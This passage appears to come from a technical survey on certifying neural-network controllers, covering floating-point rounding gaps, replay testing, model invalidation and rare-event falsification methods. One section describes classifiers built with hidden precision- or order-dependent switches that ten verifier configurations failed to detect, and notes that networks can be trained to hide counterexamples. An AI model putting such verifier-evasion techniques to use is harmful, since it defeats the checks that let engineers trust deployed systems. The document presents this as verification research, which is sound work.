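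More careful arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) attacked a certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code is formally verified. On three ordinary image classifiers, the attack found false certificates, but only for changes of about 0.000002 or less. The standard allowance is between 0.14 and 0.3, and a search among ordinary test images found no false certificates at that level.

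Murray then added a million to every value in one network's last hidden layer and made the next layer subtract it again. Over the real numbers this changes almost nothing, and the network's accuracy on test images fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But in 32-bit arithmetic, adding a million to a small value rounds off its last digits. Of the 9,549 test images that the certifier accepted, 24 now had a counterexample at the standard allowance. The certifier can't distinguish the two networks because it doesn't account for rounding.

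The first result is probably the better guide for a normally trained controller, and rounding will rarely matter where the certificate has a comfortable margin. A controller that mixes very large and very small quantities could be closer to the second result.

### When the loop uses up the margin

In a closed loop, the margin can also shrink as the system runs. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, describe a robot that drives towards a wall at distance p and updates its velocity v once per period T. If v always satisfies 0 ≤ Tv ≤ p, the robot never covers more than the remaining distance, so it can't hit the wall. In place of a network, they use the formula

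v = 10 − 100/(p + 10).

With a period of one second, a robot that starts at distance 1 is at 0.09 after one step, 0.0008 after two and 0.00000007 after three. In exact arithmetic, it approaches the wall forever without touching it. But if every velocity is 0.000005 too high, the robot touches the wall on the third step. That is about the worst rounding error that Teuber and colleagues computed for a 32-bit version of this kind of controller. Braking earlier only postpones the collision, because the rule never lets the robot back away and the errors keep moving it forward.

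They fixed this by allowing negative velocities and changing the 10 at the start of the formula to 9.5. At the wall, the robot now backs away at a speed of 0.5. They proved this version safe for errors of up to 0.25 in both the velocity and the measured distance.

They found the same weakness in a published safety rule for cruise control. The rule relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. With a revised rule, they proved an existing network safe for errors of up to 1.0 in its acceleration command. The check took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for the version without errors. With such a proof, replay can test whether the deployed controller's output ever differs from the exact output by more than the proven bound.

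### Must replay use the deployed binary and hardware?

To expose an arithmetic mismatch, a run must use the same arithmetic as the deployed system, including the order of operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built image classifiers with a hidden switch, a sum whose result depends on precision or on the order of the additions. The switch makes the network give wrong answers in some computing environments. On the same graphics processor and with the same software library, one of these networks classified 98.11% of images correctly when it processed ten at a time, and 0.11% when it processed them singly.

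Szász and colleagues also tried ten verifier configurations on the sabotaged networks. Three of these used β-CROWN, a method that α,β-CROWN builds on. All ten failed to detect both the switch that depended on precision and a switch in another network that was sensitive to a few rare orders of addition. The second switch did not go off in any of the eight environments the researchers tested, so ordinary runs would not have revealed it either.

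An honestly trained controller has no such switch, and its outputs will usually differ much less between computers. The experiment is still useful because it shows how much counts as part of the deployed system. Szász and colleagues point out that a search for counterexamples tests the deployed network only if it uses the deployed implementation. That includes the compiled program, number format, library, processor and batch size. If the deployed controller reads one state at a time, engineers should replay one state at a time, even though a development computer could process thousands together much faster. If the order of operations varies from run to run, the same input may give different outputs, so a single pass isn't enough.

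Engineers can do all of this without the whole machine. They can connect the deployed control computer to a simulated plant, or feed it logged states and compare its torques with those of the verified network. For the pendulum with B = θ² + ω² − 4, a torque error of e changes the rate of B by 16ωe. At ω = 0.5, an error of one millionth changes the rate by 0.000008, while the condition that B must not rise holds there with a margin of 0.5. The error can make B rise only where ω is below 0.000008 in magnitude. The condition is strictly false in that band, but B rises far too slowly there to matter over a run of a few seconds.

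Some verifiers can analyse the program's code directly, including its rounding, but they aren't ready to replace such tests. Manino and colleagues gave eight of them 912 neural-network tasks with known answers. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest.

The right hardware can also fail in ways that a test doesn't trigger. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) warns that radiation or a deliberate attack can flip bits in an embedded chip and silently degrade the network. A replay on that chip will show the damage only if the bits flip before or during the test.

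### Logs that contradict the plant model

Detecting errors in the plant's equations requires measurements from the plant, even if the simulation uses a perfect copy of the controller. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) observe in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that mismatches between a model and the real system often surface only in late testing, when a redesign costs the most.

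A log refutes a model only if no permitted starting state, parameter value or disturbance could have produced it, and nobody can simulate every combination. Prajna used barrier functions for this too, in a method known as model invalidation. The engineer looks for a function B that can't increase along any trajectory of the model. Measurements at two different times each define a set of possible states. If B is higher everywhere in the later set than anywhere in the earlier one, no trajectory of the model connects them, and the model is wrong.

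In the simplified pendulum, with dω/dt = −θ − ω, the function θ² + ω² never rises. Suppose a log gives θ = 1 and ω = 0, and a second later θ = 0.9 and ω = −0.7, with each value accurate to 0.01. Then θ² + ω² was at most 1.0202 at the first reading and at least 1.2682 at the second. Since the model doesn't allow any rise, it can't have produced these readings.

The same two readings also rule out every version of the model with added friction, because friction only makes θ² + ω² fall faster. Perhaps something pushed the pendulum, or the motor didn't deliver the torque that the equations assume, but the method doesn't identify the cause.

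The enclosure check described earlier tests for reachset conformance, which means that the model's reachable set contains every output the real system could produce. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, safety properties transfer from the model to the system if and only if this condition holds.

The condition is enough for a requirement such as "the angle never exceeds 1 radian", which concerns one moment at a time. It may not be enough for the magnet benchmark, where the magnet must stay within its tolerance for a full second. Lützow and colleagues explain that properties linking several moments require a model that can reproduce each whole record. Properties of the internal state require an even stricter match, and testing for it requires measurements of that state. If a pendulum has only an angle sensor, its logs can support a claim about the angle much more directly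 than a claim that V falls.

Engineers can also use conformance testing to repair the model, by keeping its equations and enlarging the disturbance bounds until its reachable sets contain every recorded output. Very large sets would be useless for proving anything about the system, so a program looks for the bounds that give the smallest sets that still contain the recorded outputs. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) applies this method to robots that touch objects, where the equations change at the moment of contact.

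Lützow, Urbano and their co-workers tested the approach on a car's brake system. They built one model to cover all the operating conditions and hardware variants on their test bench, and modelled a hydraulic unit using only its measured inputs and outputs. When they changed parts late in development, they updated the disturbance bounds and kept the rest of the model. They also proved that conformant models of separate parts form a conformant model of the whole, even when the parts feed back into each other. For a system of four parts with three variants each, engineers could then test 12 parts instead of 81 complete systems.

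Enlarging the bounds invalidates the old certificate, because the verifier proved it for smaller disturbances. In the earlier example, the pendulum's true angle was at least 0.96 but the enclosure ended at 0.95, so the engineer would enlarge the disturbance bound until the enclosure contained the reading. The new bound applies to every starting state, so an enclosure that used to end at 0.995 may now extend past 1. If it does, the verifier can no longer prove the requirement, even though every recorded run has met it.

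## Which certification errors can no run show?

A run checks a certificate along one path, for a limited time, on one version of the system. It can't reveal errors about states that no path reaches, times after the run ends, or the reasoning from the certificate conditions to the guarantee. Other checks can find many of these errors, often by evaluating a single state.

### States that no trajectory visits

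For example, no run from the initial set can show that the simplified pendulum's barrier function, B = θ² + 4ω² − 4, is false under the condition dB/dt ≤ −B wherever B ≤ 0. The condition fails at about a tenth of the states where B ≤ 0, but no run from the initial set can reach the states where it fails. Checking the condition at 50 random states where B ≤ 0 would miss every violation only about once in 200 tries.

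Sampling is harder when the certified region is a small part of the space. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained a controller for a cart that balances a pole. The region they found it recovers from fills less than 1% of the training box, so almost every random state from the box falls where the Lyapunov conditions don't apply. They therefore use gradient steps to move samples into the region. They search for violations with a gradient attack that maximises the smallest of three numbers: the rate of change of V, the amount by which V exceeds a lower limit, and the amount by which it stays below an upper one. If all three are positive, the attack has found a state inside the region where V is rising.

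### Divergence after the run ends

A hypothetical controller multiplies its single state variable x by 1.0001 at every step, 100 times a second. The claim is that x never exceeds 1, with V = x² as the Lyapunov function. Starting from 0.01, x passes 1 after about 46,000 steps, or 460 seconds. A 60-second run from the same start ends at 0.018 and looks safe, as does any 60-second run that starts below 0.54.

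The decrease condition fails at the first step, where V rises from 0.0001 to 0.00010002. But a program that ignores rises of less than one millionth would miss the failure until x reached 0.07, more than three minutes into the run. Testing the ratio between successive values of V is safer, since that ratio is 1.0002 at every step.

In a real log, sensor noise could hide the change between consecutive readings, so it helps to compare readings that are further apart. With a sensor accurate to 0.001, x was at most 0.011 at the start and at least 0.017 after a minute, so V must have risen.

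### Claims that a finite run can't contradict

Like Chang and colleagues' work, *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) leaves a small ball around the target unchecked. It does so to avoid underflow, which happens when a number is too small for the computer to represent. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) warns that a check that omits this region doesn't establish convergence to the target. Under some further conditions, the check can guarantee that the system ends up near the target.

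For example, let dx/dt = −x + 0.0005 and V = x². V falls at every state more than 0.0005 from zero, so a verifier that excludes a ball of radius 0.001 accepts V, even though x settles at 0.0005. No finite run contradicts the claim that x eventually tends to zero, but evaluating the equation once, at x = 0, does. The velocity there is 0.0005, so zero is not a resting point.

Many designs rule out this error. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the network's output at the target from its output everywhere, so the controller gives exactly the right resting command at the target. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) closes the gap completely by covering the states near the target with a mathematical bound and leaving only the outer shell to a solver.

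A single run also can't refute a claim about probability. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which a randomly disturbed system that starts at x₀ stays in the region V ≤ c forever with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c. If V(x₀) is a tenth of c, each run may have up to a one in ten chance of leaving. Many runs together can still discredit the claim. If 30 out of 100 independent runs left, the claim would almost certainly be false, because if it were true, 30 or more would leave in fewer than one in ten million such sets of runs. The conditions concern the average rate of change of V, which a program can compute from the model at any given state.

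### What undecidability rules out

No formula can give, for every neural controller, how long a run must stay clean before it proves safety for all time. This follows from a theorem in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024), which states that no program can decide, for every neural-network control system, whether it ever reaches a given set of states.

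Schilling and Zimmermann prove this by building a controller that acts as a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose program is a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. No program can decide for every two-counter machine whether it will stop. The network takes the current line number and the two counters as inputs, and each evaluation carries out one instruction. The plant just passes the network's output back as the next state, so the system reaches the target set exactly when the machine stops.

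The network needs only six hidden layers, ReLU units and whole-number weights, and the system has just one starting state. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from complicated physics or too many starting states to test.

No formula can take any such network and give a number N such that every unsafe system reaches its unsafe set within N steps. If one could, running the system for N steps would settle whether it is safe, which the theorem rules out. For the same reason, a sound verifier for unlimited time must sometimes run forever or answer "unknown".

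Bounded checks are still possible. To find out whether Schilling and Zimmermann's system reaches its target within a million steps, a program can compute those steps and check whether any of them reaches the target. The calculation can also be exact for a whole set of starting states if the set has flat faces. A ReLU network turns such a set into finitely many sets of the same kind, and the plant must do so too. For a broad class of plants, Schilling and Zimmermann also prove that a search through ever longer runs eventually finds any violation that exists, but never ends if there is none.

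The pendulum's equations contain a sine and are in continuous time, so tools use enclosures instead of exact sets. *ReachNN* (2019), which describes an early tool of this kind, notes that exact reachability is undecidable. But when such a tool returns "unknown" for a one-second requirement, it is usually because its enclosures have grown too large, as in the spacecraft-docking benchmark.

The theorem also doesn't mean that any particular controller is impossible to verify. A valid Lyapunov function proves a claim about unlimited time, and the controller that multiplies x by 1.0001 fails the function's decrease check in one step. Even a single run can occasionally cover all time, because a deterministic simulation that returns exactly to an earlier state will repeat for ever, but this proves something only about that simulation and that starting state.

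### Violations with little or no volume

Suppose a certificate condition fails only in a small box that spans 1% of the range of each of six state variables. A random state lands in the box with probability 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. At a million states a second, the first hit would take more than eleven days on average. A gradient attack may find the box much faster if the gradients lead towards it, though networks can be trained to hide counterexamples from such attacks. A verifier that repeatedly halves boxes needs about seven halvings per variable to isolate a region this size, or 42 in all, provided it can quickly rule out the other halves.

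Some violations have no volume at all. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example with two state variables and a command u of any size:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u
dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂

The proposed barrier function is b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which is positive on the safe side, so the certified region is a diamond. At each border state, some command must keep b from falling. The command −6 does this along both right-hand edges, and +6 does it along both left-hand edges, so a check of random border states finds no violation. But random sampling will practically never hit the top corner, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and where the two edges require opposite commands. There, x₂ grows at a rate of 5 whatever the controller does, so the state leaves the diamond.

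A run exposes the error at once. If the state starts at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5 and the controller outputs zero, x₂ passes 1 after 0.14 seconds. No choice of commands can prevent this failure, because x₂ grows at every state of the diamond where it is above 0.2. Replay and state sampling can therefore each find errors that the other misses.

This problem depends on a condition that requires only that a suitable command exist. It doesn't arise in the setting of Ren and colleagues' test, where a failure at a kink always comes with violations nearby.

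### Faults in the argument

The verifier's list of conditions can be incomplete even when every condition on it is true. Yang and colleagues found this problem in earlier work on discrete-time systems. The earlier method proved that V falls from every state in a box, then certified the largest region V < ρ that fit inside the box. It didn't check that the next state was still in the box.

For example, suppose the box runs from −1 to 1, with V = x² inside it and V = 0.2 at x = 3. If the controller moves the system from x = 0.95 to x = 3, V falls from about 0.90 to 0.2, as required, but the system has left the box for a state that nobody checked. A run from 0.95 would show the system leaving the box.

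If the controller always keeps the state inside the box, the conclusion is true even though the proof is incomplete. No run or sampled state can then reveal the error, because the condition missing from the proof also holds. To find it, someone has to compare the conditions the verifier checks with those the theorem requires. Yang and colleagues repaired the method by also requiring the next state to stay in the box. *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024) closes the corresponding gap in continuous time with a condition on the boundary of the checked region.

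The specification can also be so weak that it is almost impossible to violate. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, require V to fall wherever V < ρ. They point out that training could satisfy this by making V large everywhere, which would leave the guarantee covering almost no states. To prevent this, their training loss includes a term that rewards a large region. For a drone that can't measure its full state, they certified a region 164 times as large as Yang and colleagues had. Both results count as verified, so the word "verified" doesn't indicate how much a guarantee covers.

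Replaying a vacuous certificate produces no violations because its conditions never apply. To detect this, the replay program should report how many states it tested against each condition, and engineers should count how many of the intended starting states lie inside the certified region.

If a simulator uses the same wrong model as the verifier, its runs will match the proof every time. For example, if both programs use the wrong mass for a pendulum's ball, no number of simulated runs or sampled states will reveal the error, and it can be found only by taking measurements from the real pendulum.

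### Does a false certificate of a safe system matter?

A certificate that only documents a controller has no effect on its motors, so if the system never reaches an unsafe state, a wrong inequality elsewhere does no harm. Henzinger and colleagues observe that in high dimensions even an endless run visits a negligible share of the state space, so most of the work of full verification concerns states the system never reaches. Li and colleagues, who exclude a region around the target, likewise write that their check "suffices for most practical needs" if that region is small enough.

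Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018) give this position some mathematical support in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*. They prove that a Lyapunov function V can fail to decrease in small patches and still guarantee that the system ends up near its target. V may rise briefly while a trajectory crosses a patch, but if the patch is small enough, the trajectory leaves before the increase outweighs the decrease elsewhere.

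In one example, the state spirals towards zero and V is the squared distance from zero. Within 0.01 of the point (0.8, 0), V falls more slowly than elsewhere, and within about 0.0001 of that point it rises. A trajectory crosses this inner region in about a ten-thousandth of a second, during which V rises by less than 0.000002, and every trajectory still converges to zero. A random state at a distance between 0.7 and 1 from zero has about a 1 in 50 million chance of being in the inner region, and a log with 100 readings a second would almost certainly contain no reading from it.

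The theorem has demanding assumptions. The system must not stand still anywhere in the region away from the target, because otherwise it could stop inside a bad patch and stay there. Anyone applying the theorem must also know that every patch is small enough. In the example, the patch of slow decrease has an area of 0.00031, and the limit is about 0.00039. Liu and colleagues suggest using random sampling to bound the total size of the patches with high confidence. That is realistic in two dimensions, but a ball of radius 0.01 in six dimensions has a volume of about five trillionths, which is far too small for sampling to rule out.

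A false certificate becomes dangerous when someone uses it for a new purpose. The pendulum's false barrier function B = θ² + 4ω² − 4 implies that any run starting with B ≤ 0 keeps its angular velocity between −1 and 1. This is true for the original starting states. But if an engineer relies on the certificate to allow a start at rest with θ = 2, where B = 0, the pendulum reaches an angular velocity of −1.09 after 1.2 seconds. That is too fast for a bearing that can't tolerate more than 1. Retraining the controller can cause a similar problem, because the new runs may pass through states that no old run reached and where the certificate's conditions already failed.

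Some systems also use the certificate while they operate. At every moment, the controllers that Zhang and colleagues propose choose the command closest to an ordinary controller's output that the barrier function permits. A false barrier function can permit a harmful command or leave the controller with no permitted command. Monitors can also react to errors that would never have caused harm. Each warning from Henzinger and colleagues' monitor would trigger the fail-safe, whether or not the satellite was in danger.

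Judging a system by its behaviour is sound if the controller, the plant and the starting states all stay fixed, and if someone knows that the behaviour is safe, which the certificate was meant to establish. For the pendulum, a second proof using θ² + ω² shows that the error is harmless for the original starting states. Without such a proof, an engineer has only the clean runs, which look the same whether the system is safe or will pass its limit after 460 seconds.

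## Why do rare disturbance sequences escape, and what brings them within reach?

A certificate for a system with disturbances covers every sequence of disturbances within the stated bounds, but each simulation run tests only one. Engineers often draw each disturbance at random, which almost never produces the most damaging sequences.

### Twenty-two pushes in the same direction

At each step, the controller removes a tenth of the state x and a disturbance w adds between −0.1 and 0.1, so x becomes 0.9x + w. A faulty verifier has accepted a certificate that x, starting from 0, always stays between −0.9 and 0.9.

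If w is 0.1 at every step, x equals 1 − 0.9ᵗ after t steps. That is 0.891 after 21 steps and 0.902 after 22, so this run refutes the certificate. (The correct limit is 1.)

Now let each w be random, independent of the others and uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Upward and downward pushes mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of x never exceeds about 0.13, so 0.9 is almost seven standard deviations from zero. A short calculation bounds the chance of getting that far. For any positive number s, the average of e^(sw) is sinh(0.1s)/(0.1s), which is at most e^(s²/600). A push from i steps ago has shrunk by a factor of 0.9ⁱ, and the squares of these factors add up to at most 1/0.19. Because the pushes are independent, their averages multiply, so the average of e^(sx) is at most e^(s²/114). Whenever x exceeds 0.9, e^(sx) exceeds e^(0.9s), so

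P(x > 0.9) ≤ e^(s²/114 − 0.9s).

The right side is smallest at s = 51.3, where it is about 9.4 in 10¹¹. Doubling it to include x < −0.9 gives a chance below 2 in 10¹⁰ that x is outside ±0.9 at any given step. Statisticians call this a sub-Gaussian bound, because the chance of a large value falls at least as fast as under a bell curve.

A random simulation of a billion steps, or nearly four months of operation at 100 steps a second, therefore has less than a one in five chance of ever leaving the set. The chance of leaving at step 22 is only about 2 in 10⁵⁷, because all 22 pushes must be close to their limit and in the same direction.

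Random sampling rarely finds an escape even when it uses only the extreme values. If a coin flip chooses +0.1 or −0.1 at each step, there are 2²², or 4,194,304, possible sequences of 22 pushes. Only two of them leave the set, the one with every push up and the one with every push down.

A search over constant disturbances finds a run that leaves the set on its first try if it starts with the largest allowed value. If it draws the constant at random, about one run in ten still eventually leaves the set, because any constant with magnitude above 0.09 is enough. Runs with independent pushes are less likely to leave the set because the pushes average out, while in the worst sequence every push adds to the effect of the earlier ones.

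Neural controllers show the same effect. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) tests neural navigation models under a persistent current and under gusts of equal magnitude, and finds that at high severity the gusts consistently do less damage. The strongest current lowered the success rate of one model, Uni-NaVid, by 66% relative to its rate without disturbances. Another model, OmTrackVLA, had its largest drop, 80%, under a disturbance that made it veer while moving. A test with only one kind of disturbance would have ranked the models wrongly.

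Alternating disturbances can be worse than constant ones. If the controller overcorrects, so that x becomes −0.9x + w at each step, a constant disturbance of 0.1 never takes x beyond 0.1, but one that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 takes it outside ±0.9 at step 22. A search limited to constant disturbances would miss this.

The certificate condition is much easier to test. It requires that from any x between −0.9 and 0.9, every allowed w leads to another x in that range. In the original system, x = 0.9 and w = 0.1 lead to 0.91, which violates the condition. Even random pairs of x and w violate it about once in 3,200 draws, because x can be drawn near the edge of the range, which random runs almost never reach. Without such a condition, or a plant model to evaluate it with, the engineer has to search over sequences.

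### The pilot's choices in VerticalCAS

In VerticalCAS, the competition's aircraft-collision benchmark, the disturbance is how hard the pilot accelerates, which has only a few possible values. As Sasaki and colleagues describe it, the pilot's aircraft is descending towards another aircraft 129 to 133 feet below. Each second, the previous advice determines which of nine small networks issues the new advice, such as "do not descend". The two aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically after each of the next ten seconds.

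For most advice, the pilot may choose among three accelerations, so the full claim covers up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of choices from each starting height. The actual number is smaller because the strongest advice allows only one acceleration, and a pilot who already complies with repeated advice doesn't accelerate. For a starting climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the claim under the middle-acceleration rule and falsified it under the "worst" rule, which always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

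A small calculation shows how little separates the two verdicts. Assume that the networks advise "do not descend" from the first second. The pilot may then pull up at 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 feet per second squared. Starting 129 feet above the other aircraft, the vertical distances are:

| After | Middle acceleration | Weakest acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 111.2 ft | 110.5 ft |
| 2 seconds | 102.8 ft | 100.1 ft |
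| 3 seconds | 103.8 ft | 97.7 ft |

The networks may give different advice, but this assumption reproduces all eight verdicts the two tools reported for four climb rates and both rules.

Under the same assumption, 4 of the 27 possible choices in the first three seconds from this starting height end in a violation. A simulation that picked the height and every acceleration at random would find a violation about once in 21 runs. Random testing works here because two or three weak responses in a row are enough to cause a violation, whereas the earlier example needs 22 coordinated pushes.

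The "worst" rule might not be the worst possible. It picks the most dangerous acceleration for the next second, but a weak response now could make the networks issue stronger advice that leaves the pilot no choice later. Both tools verified the claim under this rule for an aircraft starting at −19.5 feet per second, but that doesn't prove the claim for every sequence of choices.

A computer could easily try all 59,049 sequences from a single starting height, but there are about 4 × 10²⁸ sequences lasting a minute, far too many to try. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) addresses the same growth in control programs, where k possible branches per step give kᴴ sequences over H steps. The tool computes bounds on the behaviour of whole groups of sequences, discards the groups it proves safe, and runs a falsifier on the rest. In tests on a water tank and a car engine, this sped up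 the search for violations by up to 98%.

Discarding sequences in groups greatly shortens the search. In the single-variable system, if |x| is at most 0.64 after ten steps, no disturbance can take it past 0.9 in the next twelve, so the search can drop all 4,096 sequences of extreme pushes that could follow. This depends on a plant model with known error bounds, since a wrong bound could make the search discard a group that contains a violation.

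### Importance sampling

When such bounds are not available, engineers can use importance sampling to estimate how often a system fails. They make dangerous disturbances more common in the simulation, then correct the estimate for this change.

The program first draws disturbances from a new distribution, called the proposal, that makes failures more likely. It then weights each run by the run's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. Finally, it adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides the sum by the total number of runs.

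In the coin-flip version of the earlier example, with runs of 22 steps, the true chance of leaving the set is 2 in 4,194,304. If a biased coin pushes up nine times out of ten, the chance that every push in a run is upward is nearly one in ten. Each such run has a weight of (0.5/0.9)²², or about 0.0000024. About 98 of 1,000 runs leave the set, which gives an estimate of about 1 in 4.2 million.

This is only half the true probability, because the biased coin produces 22 downward pushes only once in 10²² runs. Such a run would have a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁵. The method is still correct on average, because the proposal gives every failing run some probability, but nobody would simulate long enough to see the missing half, and nothing in the 1,000 runs would reveal the error.

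*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) avoids this problem by letting the proposal depend on the state. In the coin-flip example, a fair coin could decide the first push, and each later push could have a 90% chance of going in the direction x already leans. About 11% of runs would then leave the set, half of them on each side, and the weights would give the correct total.

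Their program learns such a rule by training a neural network. It repeatedly draws runs from the network, keeps some, and trains the network to produce more like them. In choosing which to keep, it favours runs that are close to failure and likely under the original distribution. They tried this on a pendulum with random torque disturbances and a conventional, rule-based controller. None of 200 ordinary random runs failed. The trained network learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it leaned, and found failures on both sides.

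Other methods combine several proposals. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) first searches for points in every important failure region, then fits a mixture of distributions to them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a defensive mixture to keep the weights bounded. If a tenth of the runs come from the original distribution, for example, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents a single run from dominating the estimate, but it doesn't help find a failure region that the search has missed.

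### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting keeps the original distribution of disturbances but uses most of the computation on runs that have already moved towards failure. A score measures how close each run has come to failure, and the engineer sets a series of score levels between a normal state and a failure. When a run reaches a level, the program saves the simulator's state and starts several copies from there, each with new random disturbances. It estimates the failure probability by multiplying the fractions of runs that got from each level to the next.

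In the coin-flip example, we can start with 1,000 runs and set the level at each step to the greatest |x| possible by then. After the second push, about half the runs have had two pushes in the same direction. The program discards the others, copies the survivors until there are 1,000 runs again, and continues. After 21 selections, the estimated failure probability is close to the correct value of (1/2)²¹, or 1 in 2,097,152. This takes 22,000 simulation steps, whereas ordinary simulation needs about 46 million to find each failure.

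With 1,000 runs, both directions normally remain at the end. With only 10, one would usually disappear after a few rounds of copying, and the program would find only the other.

Fixed levels require the engineer to know roughly what progress towards failure looks like. Adaptive splitting sets each level from the scores of the current runs. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) explains that such methods typically keep the most advanced runs, which make up a fixed fraction of the total. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which uses the method to price financial derivatives, describes how this gradually moves the whole set of runs towards the rare event.

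The score can also lead the search away from failures. In the overcorrecting system, where x becomes −0.9x + w, suppose the claim is that x never exceeds 0.9. A program that used x itself as the score, the obvious choice, and kept only the highest-scoring runs would discard a run just before it failed, because a run about to pass 0.9 must be near −0.89 one step earlier. Scoring by |x| solves the problem here, but choosing that score takes some understanding of the system.

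Splitting also requires a simulator that can save its complete state and restart from it. If the controller stores information from earlier readings, the saved state must include that information.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that some failures are always possible, such as when an oncoming car swerves into your lane at the last moment. A search that ignores probability may return many failures of this kind.

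A reinforcement learning program acts as the opponent, choosing a disturbance at each step and receiving the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward. If the run ends in failure, the program also receives a fixed reward; otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so among failing runs, the more likely ones earn a higher total reward.

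Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system then in development. They had it only as a compiled program with hidden memory, so the search couldn't set its state. Instead, the search controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search could return to an earlier point and try another continuation.

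The program builds a tree whose branches are seeds. In each simulation, it follows branches that have led to high rewards or that it has rarely tried, adds a new branch, and finishes the run with random seeds. It then updates the estimated value of every branch it followed. In these tests, the seeds determined how the pilots flew when they had no advice to follow. The pilots responded to advice after a fixed delay.

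The program searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulations of each, and found near-collisions in 18. With three aircraft, it found them in 25 of 100 encounters, with 1,000 simulations of each. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation found no near-collisions in the same computing time. Many of the near-collisions required very unusual flying, such as a pilot manoeuvring aggressively against the advice before obeying it.

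In some encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from one another, and the system told them all to climb at the same rate, so they got closer without gaining vertical separation. This type of failure pointed to a design problem that the developers already knew about and were working on.

The search found near-collisions in 18% of encounters, but this is not a failure rate, because the starting positions were chosen to be dangerous and the search controlled the pilots' movements. Over about six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision probability of about 1 in 5,700. Lee and colleagues write that in the other 82 encounters a near-collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it, so the results don't show that the system was safe in them.

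The same method can compare two systems by running both with the same seeds and rewarding the search when only one fails. Starting from 2,700 encounters, the search found 10 in which ACAS X failed and the older system, TCAS, did not. It found 22 in which only TCAS failed. Engineers could use this method to look for new failures after retraining a neural controller.

ACAS X made its decisions with large tables. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), researchers later compressed these tables into neural networks, which became one of the first subjects of neural network verification.

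Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, compared adaptive stress testing with a method that finds more varied failures. They tested a commercial truck planner, which also isn't a neural network, by adding errors to where it perceived a car cutting in ahead. The planner had no collisions in 2,000 ordinary random runs. After training on 1,000 runs, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 new runs.

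The second method trains a diffusion model, a type of generative network, on the most dangerous error sequences found so far, then draws new sequences from it. It caused collisions in only about 3% of 300 runs, and each collision took about 20 times as much effort to find. But the failures it found were more varied and much more likely to occur under the assumed sensor errors. Stress testing was prone to mode collapse, meaning it kept finding variations of the same failure. If engineers fixed that failure, stress testing's collision rate could fall from 94.6% to zero while other failures remained.

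### Training an opponent

Trying every sequence is wasteful because different sequences can lead to the same state, and the possible futures from that state are identical. In the first example, we can instead work backwards from the edge of the set. A single push can take |x| past 0.9 if it starts above 0.889, and two pushes can if it starts above 0.877. For n pushes the threshold is 1 − 0.1/0.9ⁿ, which drops below zero at n = 22. The disturbance can therefore force x out from anywhere in the set, including 0, by always pushing away from zero. Finding this takes 22 updates of one number instead of a search through four million sequences.

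The result is a disturbance policy, a rule that chooses the disturbance from the current state. If the system has only a few state variables, a computer can find the worst policy this way on a grid. For larger systems, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, train neural networks to approximate the worst policy.

Oh and colleagues train three networks together. A critic network estimates the smallest safety margin that will follow from a given state, command and disturbance. The controller network chooses commands that raise this estimate, and the disturbance network chooses disturbances that lower it. The disturbance network receives the command before choosing a disturbance, and it learns faster so that it keeps up as the controller improves. They then train the disturbance network further against many different controllers.

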